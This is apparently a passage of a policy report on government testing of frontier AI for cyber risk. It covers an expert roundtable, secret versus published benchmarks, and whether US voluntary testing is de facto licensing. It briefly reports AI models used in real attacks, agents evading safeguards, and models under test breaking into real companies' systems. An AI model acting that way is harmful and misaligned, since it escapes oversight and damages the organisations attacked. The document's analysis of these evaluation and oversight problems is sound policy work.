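
Experts also meet outside government programmes. On 17 July 2025 about fifty people from government, universities and industry attended a roundtable in Washington held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation. They broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". FAS published their conclusions the following January in *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event, so the experts were not simply repeating their sponsor's view.

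Two months after the meeting, Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. The month the conclusions came out, an attacker used Claude inside Monterrey's water utility. By April 2026, AISI was describing Mythos Preview as "a step up" over models that were already improving rapidly. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

The experts' judgement was reasonable at the time, and part of it still holds. They said that attackers kept using stolen passwords and known flaws because these worked, and the NCSC found much the same in autumn 2026. They also warned that agents able to work alone only for short periods might still speed up attacks.

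The experts' economic argument has held up poorly. They considered what each attacker would gain by developing a tool, which matters much less once somebody gives one away. One participant reasoned that criminals who already make plenty of money have no reason to build new tools. Most criminals did not have to, because one developer released ARTEX for security testing and others copied it.

They also noted that agents had evaded safeguards in experiments but not in real cyber incidents. That changed within a year, when models being tested broke into real companies' systems.

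Organisers could make such judgements safer to use by asking the group to state in advance what would change its mind. These experts might have written that they would no longer call AI's effect incremental if one group used it to attack dozens of organisations, with people making only occasional decisions. Readers of the January publication would then have known that events had already met the condition. Publishing within weeks would also help, but even then the report could not have covered a campaign that came to light in September.

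### From a meeting to a usable test

The programmes suggest an order of work for a joint process:

1. A government body sets a question that somebody has to decide, such as whether a type of model needs restrictions, and invites people who know each part of the answer.
2. The participants pool evidence about past attacks, defences and the abilities of current models.
3. They write a threat model, mark the bottlenecks and agree on what result would call for action.
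4. Engineers build the tests, and an operator checks whether the simulated system resembles a real one.
5. Evaluators run the tests, and another team repeats some of them.
6. The body publishes what it can, acts on the result and sets a date for revising the threat model.

Problems start at the second step, because much of the evidence is secret. An intelligence agency may know that a state can already get from an office network to a power station's controls, but it could lose its source by revealing how it knows. The agency could tell the group that this is possible without explaining how it is done. The group could then write a threat model, but the engineers building the range would have to guess at the details. The US order instead puts the whole benchmark inside the classified system, which lets agencies use what they know but excludes engineers at small utilities who lack security clearance.

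Companies hold much of the rest. Incident responders sell what they learn inside victims' networks, and clients may forbid them to share it. The EU offers aggregated results to companies that contribute a range, and a government could offer incident responders the same in return for what they learn.

Operators have a different reason for caution, which is legal liability. If a utility tells a workshop that an attacker could reach its backups, it creates a record that a customer's lawyer could use after a break-in. But experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that liability had improved security where it existed, and that firms underinvest in security partly because it is often unclear who is responsible for harm from AI. Stricter liability would encourage utilities to fix their backups, but it would also discourage them from telling anyone about the problem first,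 unless the law protected what they said in a workshop.

The last obstacle is a shortage of people who understand both AI and the systems under attack. Roundtable participants described a lack of "translation capacity" between AI companies and government, and doubted that CAISI had the staff to supply it. The June order gave the agencies more work within their existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

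Paying for the meetings is a minor problem. Twelve specialists at an assumed $2,000 a day each would cost $72,000 for a three-day workshop, whereas the earlier estimate for building a range like Zero Energy included about $420,000 for engineers. Getting time from specialists who are busy running or defending real systems is harder.

### Secret tests and published ones

The usual reason for keeping tests secret is to keep them out of training data. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. In July 2026, NIST started another programme based on this principle that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

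Publication is meant to let outsiders find mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model can legitimately solve 40.

- If the solutions to 20 tasks leak and the model has learned them all, it scores 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52%.
- If the designers made 20 tasks impossible by accident, it scores 0.4 × 80 = 32%.

Secrecy prevents the first error but hides the second, which is probably worse for a security agency because a score that is too low could lead it to clear a dangerous model. AISI once configured a task so that no model could solve it. On Zero Energy it made the opposite mistake and gave the models a head start, which readers could allow for only because AISI disclosed it.

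The NSA's benchmark has less protection against such errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to notice a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would keep the final decision. The paper concedes that the extra check takes time, which could be a problem in a 30-day window, but the research centres could check the benchmark itself before any model arrives.

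Evaluators can also publish much about a test without giving away the tasks. The Kimi K3 assessment includes the number of runs, the token limit, the state of the safeguards and the main ways the range differs from a real company. These details help readers judge the result without giving developers anything to train a model on. Evaluators could also release tasks once they have replaced them, so that outsiders can check them for errors.

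The argument about training data justifies keeping the tasks secret, but not which models the US framework covers, who gets early access or what happens to a model that qualifies. A government might still want to keep the exact threshold secret, so that developers cannot aim just below it and rivals cannot learn which abilities worry the NSA. But Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer at Protect Democracy, told Marcus that secret criteria make both corruption and avoidable mistakes more likely. Her argument is strongest for the choice of trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and publishing the qualifications would not help attackers.

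### Does voluntary testing become licensing?

Critics from different political camps say the American system is voluntary only on paper. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

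The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof of an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of intervening without clear rules in individual companies.

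The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this clause as ruling out an AI equivalent of the agency that approves medicines. It also argues that the order creates a useful government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous, and that any later mandatory system would need one.

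The clause is narrower than that reading suggests, because it limits only what one section authorises and leaves the government's other powers alone. The administration used export controls, not the order, against Anthropic. Both June cases also came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of how the government behaves but not of how the framework works. The best test would be a case in which a developer declined to take part, or released a covered model on its own schedule, and suffered no penalty.

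If developers really can decline, the framework has the opposite weakness. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage will have gaps if major companies stay out. Both criticisms can be true, because a system without published rules can be harsh on a company the government distrusts and have no effect on one that doesn't take part. Just Security observes that industries often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and after June, avoiding a forced withdrawal would be an obvious motive.

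Some of the critics would accept a real licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to it doing so arbitrarily and after the fact. These critics are concerned with whether companies can know the rules in advance.

The consequences of a high score also affect the quality of the tests. A developer that expects a high score to delay its product has a reason to give evaluators less help with elicitation, and a model tested with poor tools looks safer than it is. Published rules would not remove this incentive, but they would show the developer what consequences to expect, which might be less severe than it fears. The EU can partly remedy the problem by using its power to demand access and run its own tests, because the result then depends less on what the developer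 chooses to share.
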